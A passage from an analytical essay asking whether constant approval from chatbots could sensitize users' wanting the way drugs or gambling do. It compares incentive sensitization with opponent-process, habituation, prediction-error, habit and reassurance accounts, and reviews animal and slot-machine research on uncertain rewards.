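Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the first cue has a pull of 9 and the second has 10. When κ increases to 1.5, the first cue's pull stays at 9 and the second's rises to 15, because only the second cue comes immediately before the reward.

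The researchers gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month and recorded from the ventral pallidum. In untreated rats, the neurons responded most to the first cue, which carried the most information about what was coming. In sensitized rats, the response shifted toward the second cue, but the response to the sugar did not change. The shift appeared the first time the sensitized rats encountered the cues again, before they could learn anything new about the sugar.

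Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes the rats wanted the second cue more. The rats' behavior supports the assumption, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second cue than during the first. For chatbots, the model implies that sensitization would mainly increase wanting in the last moments before approval, when the app is open and a reply is on its way. But the 1.5 in the example is invented, and the model is not evidence that praise would raise κ by that much or at all.

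### The conditions that matter

Sensitization depends heavily on the pattern of use. Robinson and Berridge report that rats that take cocaine in binges separated by pauses become more strongly sensitized, and behave more like addicts, than rats with continuous access for six or more hours a day. Chatbot use also comes in bursts, but the similarity may be superficial. The pauses matter in the drug experiments because they make the level of cocaine in the brain rise and fall sharply, and it isn't clear that a gap between compliments does anything similar. Uncertainty about whether a reward will come can also increase the pull of its cues, even when the rewards are not spaced out.

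Cues determine when a sensitized person feels an urge for the reward. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pressed it in bursts while a sugar cue was present. Sensitization made the bursts larger, but they faded when the cue ended. People can also trigger the urge by vividly imagining the reward, so a chatbot user might trigger it by picturing the reply.

Context can turn the effect of a cue on or off. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette midway through a long flight, when they know they can't have one, but the craving returns as the plane nears its destination. Sensitized responses to drugs often don't appear in places the person doesn't associate with the drug. A laboratory test of chatbot users could miss sensitization for the same reason, so researchers would do better to test people on their own phones in the places where they normally use them. Chatbots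 are also available almost everywhere, so users may get less of the relief that flight attendants get in midair.

Stress and excitement both make cues trigger stronger wanting in people who are already sensitized. The effect of excitement may explain why even a promotion or a lottery win reportedly increases relapse in some people. Users often go to a chatbot for reassurance when they are upset, which is when its cues would trigger the strongest wanting in a sensitized user.

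People also differ greatly in how easily they become sensitized, partly because of genes, sex, hormones and earlier stress or trauma. Robinson and Berridge note that only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those who take prescribed opioids for pain go on to problematic use. If approval sensitizes anyone, it probably affects a minority, and averaging across users could hide the effect. For example, if κ rises from 1 to 1.5 in 5% of users and stays at 1 in the rest, then with a learned value of 10 the average pull rises only from 10 to 10.25. Most trials would miss a change of 2.5%.

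### From drugs to approval

Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people are so prone to sensitization that it can develop through gambling, food or sex alone. Their evidence is mostly about how people respond to cues. For example, gambling cues produce stronger mesolimbic responses in compulsive gamblers than in other people.

Evidence from daily life also supports the comparison with drugs. Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026), in *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, cite studies that repeatedly surveyed people on their phones and found that a rise in craving made gambling more likely over the next few hours. Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026), in *When cues take the wheel*, include internet gaming in their review because it involves neither a drug nor food and depends on learned cues. They conclude that several partly overlapping processes, including incentive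 salience, explain the power of cues across these disorders.

The most obvious objection to extending the theory to approval is that addictive drugs act on the brain's chemistry, often raising dopamine far more than ordinary rewards such as compliments do. The standard reply is based on a brain-imaging study of eight men who played a video game for money. According to *Internet and Gaming Addiction*, the change in their dopamine signal was similar to the change after an injection of amphetamine or methylphenidate (Ritalin).

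That reply is weak, since a study of eight men in a single session can't show that the response grows with repetition, and most people who play video games never become addicted. A better reply is that intense wanting can arise without any drug. Robinson and Berridge describe people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, who crave food constantly and whose brains overreact to food cues even after a meal. But these cases don't show that frequent praise can have the same effect, since a missing hormone is a very different cause.

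Brain studies of behavioral addictions also conflict. Linnet describes a study in which the ventral striatum responded more strongly to expected winnings in 15 people with gambling disorder than in 16 healthy people. But *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* cites an analysis of 25 studies in which the striatum responded less strongly in people with drug or gambling addictions while they anticipated a reward. *Disordered gambling* points out that an underactive reward system supports a rival theory, in which people pursue intense rewards to make up for a deficiency.

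Defenders of sensitization can answer that all 25 studies used money, while the theory predicts a heightened response to the addiction's own cues. This is a good answer for cocaine, but it is weak for gambling because money is the reward. Even when studies use the addiction's own cues, the heightened response doesn't always appear where the theory predicts. *Neural substrates of cue reactivity and craving in gambling disorder* cites an analysis of alcohol studies that found heightened responses mainly outside the usual reward network.

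The deficiency theory has problems too. Its supporters often cite the low levels of dopamine D2 receptors in people addicted to drugs, but Robinson and Berridge argue that heavy drug use could cause the shortage. Gambling is a useful comparison because it involves no drug. *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports no marked difference in D2 and D3 receptors between pathological gamblers and healthy people. So a behavioral addiction doesn't seem to require a shortage of receptors.

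Most of these studies scanned people only after they had become addicted, so the differences may have existed beforehand. In *Structural and Functional Brain Patterns of Non-Motor Syndromes in Parkinson's Disease*, untreated patients who later developed compulsions already had different brain networks from other patients. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, those with compulsions were more likely to have had similar problems in the past.

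These findings fit Robinson and Berridge's theory, which assumes that some people are more vulnerable than others. The effects of dose and duration in Parkinson's patients suggest that exposure also matters. But a gambler who responds strongly to slot machines could have been sensitized by years of gambling, or could have started gambling because he always responded that way.

Some researchers reject the separation of wanting from liking more broadly. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines motivation as the pursuit of anticipated rewards and emotion as the state that follows when a reward arrives or doesn't. He counts praise as a reward. On his account, people who want praise more should also expect more from it, unless they are acting out of habit. On the κ model, by contrast, they can expect 10 units of pleasure and still feel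 a pull of 15. Researchers could test the two accounts by asking users to predict how much they will enjoy the chatbot's next reply and comparing their predictions with how hard they work to get it.

Craving approval can also be a normal response to having too little of it. Allache and colleagues note that isolated people crave social contact much as fasting people crave food. In the κ model, loneliness would raise κ temporarily, as hunger does, and an evening with friends should lower it. If a user still felt just as drawn to the chatbot after a week of warm company, sensitization would be a more plausible explanation.

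Extending sensitization to gambling seems reasonable to me on this evidence, though far from established. Extending it to approval is still an argument by analogy. Approval is rewarding and chatbots surround it with cues, but the same is true of many pleasures that people enjoy for years without craving them.

### Whether the wanting would spread to other approval

If approval did sensitize a user, the effect might be limited to the chatbot, since animal experiments show that wanting can be narrow. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever the rats encountered a particular reward. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse. When the researchers paired the stimulation with a rod that gave mild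 electric shocks, rats repeatedly returned to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Similarly, Parkinson's medication acts on the dopamine system as a whole, yet one patient gambles, another shops, and others develop several compulsions at once. *Brain Imaging and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* reports that patients with compulsions released more dopamine in response to reward cues than patients without them, but it reports no difference between patients with one compulsion and those with several. The size of the dopamine response therefore doesn't seem to determine how many things a person craves.

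Zhang and colleagues give each kind of reward its own κ, so the effect of a chatbot's praise on the pull of other people's praise depends on whether the brain treats them as the same kind of reward. Suppose a manager's praise has a learned value of 12. Its pull stays at 12 if κ rises to 1.5 only for the chatbot, but increases to 18 if κ rises that much for approval in general. We can't tell from the model which would happen.

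There is some evidence that exposure to one reward can increase the response to another, which researchers call cross-sensitization. In the amphetamine experiments, for example, the drug made the rats want sugar more. Zhang and colleagues also mention that some people addicted to cocaine become hypersexual. In the other direction, Robinson and Berridge report that unpredictable food rewards made rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later. But nearly all of these cases involve a drug.

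*Effects of acute stress on cue reactivity and implicit cognitions* offers a closer comparison. Researchers showed compulsive online shoppers and other people login pages from shopping websites and social networks. The compulsive shoppers reported stronger urges in response to both, by 1.47 standard deviations for the shopping pages and 1.09 for the social networks, which the researchers had included only for comparison. Wanting may have spread from shopping to social media. But the shoppers may have been more responsive to everything online from the start, and social networks carry plenty of advertising.

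Shared cues would give wanting a more specific way to spread. If a phone makes the same sound for a chatbot's reply and a friend's message, the sound could come to trigger wanting in both cases. Phrases the chatbot uses all the time, such as "great question," could do the same. This spread should be strongest for approval that looks and sounds like the chatbot's, such as comments and likes on the same phone, and weakest for approval like a manager's nod in a meeting. Researchers could test this by changing the chatbot's notification sound and seeing whether the old sound still makes users reach for their phones.

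## What tolerance, habituation and prediction error predict instead

A user who opens a chatbot more and more often but enjoys its praise less than before may not be sensitized, because several simpler theories predict much the same behavior. These theories differ from incentive-sensitization theory, and from each other, in what they predict about how he will feel when he stops, whether he will still want the chatbot a month later, and how he will respond to his friends' approval.

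One example can illustrate most of these predictions. An imagined user has 20 sessions with a chatbot, one a day, and in each it praises him once, which is worth 10 units of pleasure. The numbers are made up, so they show the direction of each prediction but not its likely size.

### A low that grows with use

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the brain automatically counteracts strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A reward produces a pleasant reaction, the a-process, which starts at once, ends when the reward ends and stays about the same size however often the reward comes. The a-process sets off an unpleasant counter-reaction, the b-process, which builds slowly and outlasts the reward. The person feels the difference between the two:

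*feeling = a − b*

With repetition, the b-process starts sooner, becomes stronger and takes longer to fade. Without it, the b-process weakens again.

In the example, a stays at 10. If b grows evenly from 1 in the first session to 6 in the twentieth, net pleasure falls from 9 to 4. When the praise ends, only b remains, so the low deepens from −1 to −6. The user now enjoys the praise less and feels worse without it. He also has a new reason to come back, which is relief. If he opens the chatbot while he is still at −6, praise lifts him 10 points to 4, and 6 of those points are relief from the low.

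With repetition, the high shrinks but the low that follows grows, whereas in a simple rebound the low would shrink too. Solomon and Corbit's clearest evidence comes from dogs that received electric shocks. At first the shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute, and afterwards the rate dipped 20 to 30 beats below normal. After several sessions the shocks barely raised it, but the dip sometimes exceeded 50 beats and lasted for minutes. Solomon and Corbit saw the same pattern in opioid users, who lose the euphoria while withdrawal gets worse.

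Whether praise could have this effect depends partly on how long its counter-reaction lasts. Solomon and Corbit describe a laboratory dog that eats a single M&M, stares tensely at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then wanders off. The craving passes so quickly that the dog doesn't need another M&M to end it, and no lasting cycle develops. A chatbot's compliment seems closer to an M&M than to heroin. Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, includes "achievement and recognition" among the pleasures he believed fit the theory but offers no experiment on praise.

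The gaps between rewards matter too. Solomon describes experiments in which his colleague Starr showed ducklings a moving object that they treated as their mother, and they gave distress calls when it disappeared. Starr showed it 12 times, for 30 seconds each time. With one-minute gaps, the calling grew until it filled about three quarters of the minute after each removal. With two-minute gaps it grew less, and with five-minute gaps it didn't grow at all. Other ducklings saw the object for six minutes without a break, and they called as much the first time it disappeared as the one-minute group did by the end. They had no earlier disappearances to learn from, so Solomon concluded that conditioning was an unlikely explanation for the increased calling.

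If praise works this way, one compliment a day may be too few to build tolerance. The counter-reaction would fade before the next session, so b would stay at 1 and net pleasure at 9. A user who asks 30 questions in an evening would be more likely to develop a growing low. But researchers don't know how long the gap between compliments would have to be to prevent this. When Starr used an object that honked, the distress grew quickly even with gaps of more than five minutes. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* describes a computer model in which the b-process grows even if it has fully died away before each new reward.

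Starr also separated ducklings from the object for several days, until they stopped calling. When he showed it to them again, the distress came back after fewer exposures than it had first taken to develop. If a user returned to a flattering chatbot after a break, the lows might likewise come back faster than they had first developed.

### When the baseline falls

Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, gives the opponent process a biological basis. On his account, heavy drug use weakens the brain's reward system and activates its stress systems. With continued use, mood does not fully recover between doses, and its baseline drifts downward. Koob calls this allostasis, meaning the body settles around a new set point instead of returning to the old one.

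His evidence includes experiments in which rats could work for a small electric current to the brain's reward pathways. The weakest current they will work for is their reward threshold, and a higher threshold suggests that rewards have less effect on them. Rats with access to cocaine for six hours a day took more of it as the days went on. Their thresholds rose before their intake did, and had not returned to normal by the next session. Rats with one hour's access showed neither change. In dependent rats, drugs that block the stress chemical CRF reduced the extra drug taking.

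Since the current is a different reward from cocaine, the higher thresholds suggest that the rats had become less sensitive to reward more generally. If frequent praise had a similar effect, the user would also enjoy dinner, music and his friends' approval less. That is a much stronger claim than saying he would get bored with the chatbot.

Koob disagrees with Robinson and Berridge about whether distress or sensitized wanting mainly drives addiction. Koob says little evidence supports the idea that addiction progresses through sensitization. Robinson and Berridge, writing nearly a decade later, cite a growing number of studies in which drug cues produce heightened brain responses in people with addictions. They also point to relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Rats will seek stimulation of CRF systems in some of the regions Koob emphasizes, so even CRF may not always work through distress.

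Robinson and Berridge have the stronger case on late relapse. But they accept that many people take drugs to avoid feeling bad, so distress could still explain why a heavy chatbot user returns the same evening. The simplest check would be to ask him whether he feels worse between sessions than he did before he started using the chatbot.

### Praise that becomes familiar

Habituation can also make praise less enjoyable, but without a low afterwards. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) showed 104 people, mostly students, the two pleasant and two unpleasant photographs that had affected each of them most. Participants saw each picture ten times and rated their feelings after every viewing. Reactions to the pleasant pictures started at about 20 out of 30 and fell by about 0.63 points per viewing, so the pictures had lost more than a quarter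 of their effect by the tenth. Reactions to the unpleasant pictures fell more slowly, by 0.45 points per viewing. A second experiment, with more than 200 people, also found faster habituation to pleasant pictures.

In the first experiment, people with many anxiety symptoms habituated to pleasant pictures faster (0.80 points per viewing) than people with few (0.47). If praise works like the pictures, anxious users would tire of compliments soonest, even though they may have the most reason to seek reassurance.

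Chatbot praise varies more than a repeated photograph, which should slow habituation. But habituation can spread to stimuli with shared features, according to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*. A stock phrase like "great question" should therefore lose its effect quickly, perhaps even when a colleague says it. A break should restore at least some of the effect. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, the response recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops, although some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

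*Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops early, so an average across users could hide all three patterns.

Habituation alone would not make users want the chatbot more. If they habituated to the praise and nothing else changed, they would use the chatbot less, or keep using it for its answers.

### Praise that stops being a surprise

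In prediction-error learning, praise loses its effect because the user comes to expect it. Each time, he compares the praise with what he expected and moves his expectation part of the way toward it:

*surprise = praise received − praise expected*

*new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × surprise*

Suppose the user expects nothing at first and has a learning rate of 0.2. In session 1 he receives 10, so the surprise is 10 and his expectation rises to 2. In session 2 he receives 10 again, so the surprise is 8 and his expectation rises to 3.6. The table shows this process and the opponent process over the same 20 sessions.

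| Session | Expected praise | Surprise | Counter-reaction (b) | Net pleasure (a − b) | Low afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.6 | −3.4 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 0.14 | 6 | 4 | −6 |

Experiments suggest that surprise strongly affects how approval makes people feel. Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, told 40 people that 184 strangers had read their online profiles. The strangers supposedly came from four groups, which approved of participants 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. Participants knew which groups were more approving but not the exact rates. Their self-esteem rose most when someone from the least approving group liked them, and fell most when someone from the most approving group didn't. A chatbot that always approves resembles an extreme version of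 the most approving group, so its praise should add little to self-esteem and any criticism should hurt.

The average learning rate in that study was only 0.04. At that rate, the surprise in the example would still be 6.9 in session 10 and 4.6 in session 20. But a real chatbot might give 20 compliments in an afternoon. The effect of each surprise on self-esteem faded quickly. On average, it kept about 65% of its strength from one verdict to the next, so about 12% was left five verdicts later.

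*Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed results from the same task for 121 people. It found that momentary self-esteem depended on how fast people believed approval was changing, rather than on how much approval they had. If this is right, a chatbot could keep raising a user's self-esteem only by becoming more and more approving. The paper's model fitted about 10% of participants much better than the alternatives did, but for most people it was only as good or slightly better.

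More lavish praise might not help either. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from the chance of getting it. Happiness depended on surprises about the chance of a reward, not about its size. If praise works the same way, replacing "good" with "brilliant" would do little for a user who already expected a compliment. If users instead build tolerance, stronger praise should restore the effect. Researchers could therefore compare the two accounts by making praise more lavish while keeping it just as predictable.

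Now suppose the praise is worth 0 or 20 at random. The average is still 10, but the user can't learn to predict what will come next. If he expects 10, a compliment surprises him by +10 and its absence by −10. If he expects 14, the surprises are +6 and −14, which also average 10 in size. The surprises never fade, but half of them are disappointments, so uncertain praise doesn't make him happier on average. Whether it makes him want the chatbot more is a separate question, and gambling research offers better evidence on it.

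Prediction-error learning can easily look like sensitization. If wanting follows expectation and liking follows surprise, the user will report in his questionnaires that he wants the chatbot more and likes it less over the 20 sessions, even though he has only learned what it does.

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* found that mood in gambling tasks depended more on prediction errors than on the expected value of the gamble. But liking probably doesn't depend on surprise alone, since people enjoy the coffee they expect every morning.

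### Habit and relief from doubt

A user may also keep opening the chatbot out of habit, for example whenever he writes a difficult email.

Researchers often test for habits by making the reward worthless and seeing whether the behavior continues. With a chatbot, they could convince the user that it approves of everyone's emails. If he still asked it to check his, habit would be a possible explanation. Robinson and Berridge object that this test can't identify habit, because sensitized wanting would also continue after the reward lost its value. They add that people with addictions constantly find new ways to get money and drugs, which automatic routines can't explain.

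A better test might be to move the chatbot's icon to another screen and see whether the user looks for it. Some habit theorists argue that strong habits acquire a "Must Do!" quality, which could also make him look. But Robinson and Berridge reply that this explanation relies on motivation.

Relief from doubt can keep someone using a chatbot even if they get no pleasure from it. Solomon and Corbit begin their paper with an invented case of a woman who finds a lump in her breast and is terrified. Her doctor offers no praise, but he ends her fear by telling her that it is only a clogged gland, and she leaves elated.

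Reassurance from a chatbot could work through negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Suppose a user is so unsure about a message to his sister that his mood is −8. The chatbot tells him the message is fine, and his mood rises to −1. He still doesn't feel good, but asking has made him feel 7 points better, so he is more likely to ask next time. If he always asks, he never finds out that he could have safely sent the message unchecked, so the next one may make him just as anxious. People with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder can go through a similar cycle, asking the same question again when the relief wears off.

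Opponent-process theory predicts instead that when an unpleasant experience is repeated, the distress shrinks and the relief grows. Solomon and Corbit give the example of parachutists, who are often terrified on their first jump but, with experience, become less afraid and feel exhilarated after landing. If chatbot users became more doubtful the more they asked for reassurance, the theory would explain their behavior poorly.

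Koob distinguishes reward craving, which drugs and their cues trigger, from relief craving, which stress triggers. Researchers could test for the same distinction in a chatbot user by having some replies praise him warmly without answering his question and others say only "Yes, that's fine." Someone who wanted praise should prefer the warm replies, and someone who wanted reassurance should prefer the plain ones. Stress can also strengthen sensitized wanting, so researchers would need to check whether the user still felt drawn to the chatbot when he had no doubts.

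### Why a friend's approval might disappoint

Easy approval from a chatbot could also raise the standard by which the user judges approval from other people. Suppose a friend's "sounds fine" is worth 4 and the user is accustomed to approval worth 5, so he is slightly disappointed. If the chatbot raises his standard to 8, the same words fall 4 points short. This contrast effect could explain why the friend's approval no longer resolves his doubts, even if he doesn't crave approval.

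The effect depends on whether a user expects the same amount of praise from everyone. In Will and colleagues' experiment, people learned to expect different things from the four groups of strangers. A user could similarly expect constant praise from the chatbot and very little from his manager. The manager's praise would then surprise him and keep its effect.

But in the experiment, a color showed which group each stranger belonged to, so the groups were easy to tell apart. The experiment also didn't test whether approval from a generous group made the other groups' approval less satisfying. Contrast seems most likely when a user shows a friend a plan that a chatbot has just called excellent. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to consult the friend or the chatbot first.

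### How tolerance can hide sensitization

Tolerance and sensitization can develop together, which caused confusion in research on cocaine. Critics of incentive-sensitization theory pointed out that rats with access to cocaine for at least six hours a day didn't show two of the main signs of sensitization, a greater increase in activity and a greater release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that later experiments found both signs in such rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Tolerance and withdrawal had apparently hidden them at first.

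The κ model from the previous section shows how this might happen. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot has raised κ from 1 to 1.5, but tolerance temporarily cuts the response to 60% of what it would otherwise be. With praise worth 10, the pull two days after stopping is 10 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 9. This is less than the original 10, so a researcher would conclude that the user wanted the chatbot less than when he started. A month later, the tolerance has worn off and the pull is 15.

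Testing soon after a user stops can also overestimate lasting wanting. If he feels low, he may want the chatbot for relief, and that wanting may disappear when his mood recovers. Robinson and Berridge add that withdrawal can temporarily increase the pull of drug cues.

Relief could also help make wanting last longer. *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams* reports that alcohol-dependent rats were in a strongly negative state during withdrawal, and suggests that alcohol gained value for them because it ended that state. A chatbot that reliably ended a user's low moods could become more attractive in the same way.

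Researchers should therefore measure wanting more than once, for example after two days, a week and a month. The evidence for masking comes from rats that took very large amounts of cocaine, so it may not apply to praise.

### Telling the accounts apart

The table gives each account's simplest prediction for a user who receives frequent praise. Some entries, especially those about human approval, extend the theories beyond what their authors tested.

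| Account | Liking over time | Wanting over time | Mood on stopping | Wanting after a month away | Response to cues | Steady versus uncertain praise | Effect on human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive sensitization | May rise, fall or stay level | Keeps rising after learning levels off | No low needed | Still high, perhaps higher | Strong and growing | Uncertainty may increase the pull | None, unless wanting spreads |
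| Opponent process | Falls | Rises as the low deepens | A low that deepens with use | Mostly gone, but quick to return with use | Strongest during the low | Short gaps matter more than uncertainty | May serve as a substitute |
| Koob's version | Falls for many rewards | Rises as the baseline falls | A deeper, longer low | Lasts as long as the stress changes do | Stress is an important trigger | No clear difference | Less enjoyable |
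| Habituation | Falls, but recovers with novelty or a break | Level or falling | No low | Near its starting level | Weakens | Varied praise stays fresh longer | Similar praise may also go stale |
| Prediction error | The boost fades as praise becomes expected | Rises, then levels off | No low from stopping; disappointment if expected praise fails to come | Close to its earlier level | Grows, then levels off | Steady praise loses its boost; uncertain praise keeps producing highs and lows | Surprising praise keeps its effect |
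| Habit | No particular change | Low, though use continues | Little change | Low, but the routine may return in its old setting | The setting triggers the action without much desire | Little difference once the habit forms | None |
| Contrast | Little change for the chatbot | No rise needed | No low | Little change | No particular change | Only the average matters | Less satisfying, especially just after chatbot praise |
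| Reassurance-seeking | Little pleasure at any stage | Rises if self-doubt grows | Unresolved doubt | High if the doubt remains | Doubt is the main trigger | Dependable answers relieve more | Works if the person sounds sure |

The columns on liking and wanting over time are the easiest to measure but the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because liking can fall under five of the eight accounts and wanting can rise under five. The user's mood when he stops and his wanting after a month away distinguish them better. If he feels low for a few days and his wanting fades as his mood recovers, an opponent process is the most likely explanation. If he never feels low but the chatbot's cues still draw him strongly a month later, sensitization becomes more plausible.

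Those two columns don't distinguish sensitization from prediction-error learning, because a user who has learned to expect praise will probably still expect it a month later. Only a further rise in wanting after learning has leveled off would point to sensitization. Comparing steady with uncertain praise would help identify prediction errors, but it would be less useful for identifying sensitization, since both accounts give uncertainty a role.

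Varying the spacing of praise might distinguish sensitization from the opponent process. Starr's ducklings became more distressed when the gaps were short, while cocaine sensitized rats more strongly when they took it in bursts separated by pauses. Researchers could give two groups of users the same number of compliments, close together for one group and spread out for the other. Choosing the gaps would be difficult because nobody knows how long the aftereffects of a compliment last.

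## Gambling design and the effect of uncertain rewards

Gambling is the best-established addiction that involves no drug. A slot machine, like a chatbot, affects people only through what they see and hear, so the features that make gambling addictive are a reasonable guide to what might make approval addictive. The most important feature may be uncertainty about when the reward will come, which is missing when a chatbot always approves.

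### How slot machines pay out

Psychologists call the rule that links actions to rewards a schedule. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat gets a reward after a set number of lever presses, such as every twentieth. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies unpredictably around an average. The press right after a reward is never rewarded on the fixed schedule, so that is a natural time to stop, whereas any press might be rewarded on the variable one. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* (Zack, Featherstone and colleagues, 2014) cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that variable schedules are the basis of gambling's appeal, or at least of its persistence.

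Slot machines use a variable schedule in which every spin has the same chance of winning, however long the player has been losing. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) used the design documents for a machine called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania to analyze all 259 million possible outcomes. A player who bets on one line of symbols wins on 5.1% of spins, or about once in 20, and has a 35% chance of going 20 spins without a win.

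Players typically spin every three to six seconds, or 600 to 1,200 times an hour. Even a player betting on one line would win 30 to 60 times an hour. Researchers generally regard fast, continuous games as the most harmful. Speed adds to the effect of every other feature because it determines how many uncertain rewards a person gets in an evening.

### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once. On Lobstermania with 15 lines in play, 14.2% of spins return more than the player bet. Another 18.4% return something, but less than the bet, and the machine still flashes and chimes. Dixon and colleagues call these outcomes losses disguised as wins. For example, a player who bets $3.75 and "wins" $1.25 has lost $2.50. The lights and chimes therefore follow 32.6% of spins, compared with 5.1% with one line in play.

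Students new to slot machines played Lobstermania for half an hour with the researchers' money, while the researchers measured finger sweat, a sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable recordings, sweating increased about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses. But their heart rates slowed most after real wins, which suggests that wins caught their attention more than disguised losses did. Arousal is also not the same as wanting to play again.

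Cheerful sounds seem to be part of the reason players mistake disguised losses for wins. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the sounds after these losses with a negative one. Players then treated the outcomes more like ordinary losses, judging by how long they waited before the next spin. Players who mistake disguised losses for wins may believe they win much more often than they do, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

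### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that comes close to a win, such as a reel that stops one symbol too late. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested the effect of near misses on 40 volunteers, using a slot machine with two reels of six icons each. Either the player or the computer chose an icon on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. The player won 50 pence if it stopped on the same icon, which happened on one spin in six. On two spins in six it stopped one place away, a near miss, and on the other three it stopped further off. After each spin, players rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue.

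When players had chosen the icon themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than clear misses, but near misses made them more eager to continue. When the computer had chosen it, near misses didn't make them more eager to play. Most of the effect came from spins in which the icon passed through the winning position and stopped just beyond it.

After a near miss, wanting rose and liking fell within seconds. But each person played for a single session, so the experiment doesn't show that wanting grows with repetition. Clark and colleagues favor a different explanation. In target practice, a near miss is a sign of improving skill and a good reason to try again. Slot machine players who picked the icon may also feel that they are getting better, even though a near miss there isn't a sign of skill.

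The researchers scanned another 15 people as they played. The ventral striatum responded more to near misses than to clear misses, regardless of who had chosen the icon, so its response alone can't explain why near misses made players want to continue only when they had chosen the icon themselves. People whose insula, a region that tracks bodily feelings, responded more strongly tended to hold more of the mistaken beliefs common among gamblers, such as thinking they can tell when a win is due.

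According to *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, several other studies found that near misses are frustrating but motivating. Their results differ on whether near misses cause more arousal than wins or clear misses. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which near misses led players to report more wins.

### Why an unreliable cue can attract more

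When a metal lever slides into a rat's cage shortly before food arrives, some rats go to the lever and sniff or gnaw it, although this doesn't affect the food. Researchers call this sign-tracking and treat it as evidence that the lever has acquired incentive salience. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts more sign-tracking than one always followed by a reward. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that other species show similar effects, which can persist after the reward becomes predictable.

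The κ model can be used to estimate how large this effect must be. If the food is worth 10, a lever that always works has a learned value of 10, while one that works half the time has a learned value of 5. If κ is 1 for the reliable lever, the unreliable one can have a stronger pull only if uncertainty raises its κ above 2.

Heck and colleagues describe several explanations for the effect of uncertain rewards. Dopamine may stay high because the animal never finishes learning what the cue means, stress systems may mobilize extra effort, or the animal may be seeking information. If the last explanation is right, a chatbot user might be drawn to unpredictable replies out of curiosity, without wanting approval any more than before.

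Linnet describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw symbols that predicted a reward with different probabilities. Dopamine neurons fired briefly when a symbol appeared, and this burst was larger the more likely the reward was. Their activity could then build up until the outcome, and the buildup was greatest when the chance was 50%. It followed the variance of the outcome:

*uncertainty = p × (1 − p)*

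Here p is the chance of a reward. Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.19 when p is 25% or 75%, and zero when the reward always or never comes.

In this experiment, uncertainty increased only the buildup of dopamine, though people often cite it as evidence that uncertainty increases dopamine in general. Heck and colleagues link sign-tracking to the initial burst, which in the monkeys was largest for the most reliable symbol. So the experiment doesn't fully explain why rats prefer the unreliable lever.

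There is less evidence from people. In attention experiments that Heck and colleagues review, cues for uncertain rewards distracted people more than other cues, even when this hurt their performance. In Chicago Booth's *Uncertainty Can Improve Motivation*, researchers recommend that bottle-recycling machines pay uncertain refunds, because people enjoy finding out what they have won. If that enjoyment is why people come back, uncertainty increases liking as well as wanting.

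### Whether uncertain rewards cause sensitization

Researchers can test whether uncertainty has a lasting effect by training rats on different reward schedules and later giving them amphetamine. If the dopamine system has become sensitized, the drug should increase the rats' activity more than it usually does.

Zack and colleagues describe an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for saccharin, a sweetener, in 55 daily sessions. Some rats got it after every 20 presses, and others after a varying number that averaged 20. After a low dose of amphetamine, the rats on the variable schedule moved about 50% more than those on the fixed schedule. After an injection of salt water, the two groups were equally active.

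According to *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, rats trained on variable schedules of saccharin later took more amphetamine than rats trained on fixed ones. The test measured their motivation to take the drug by requiring more work for each successive dose. The rats trained on variable schedules had also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while working for the saccharin.

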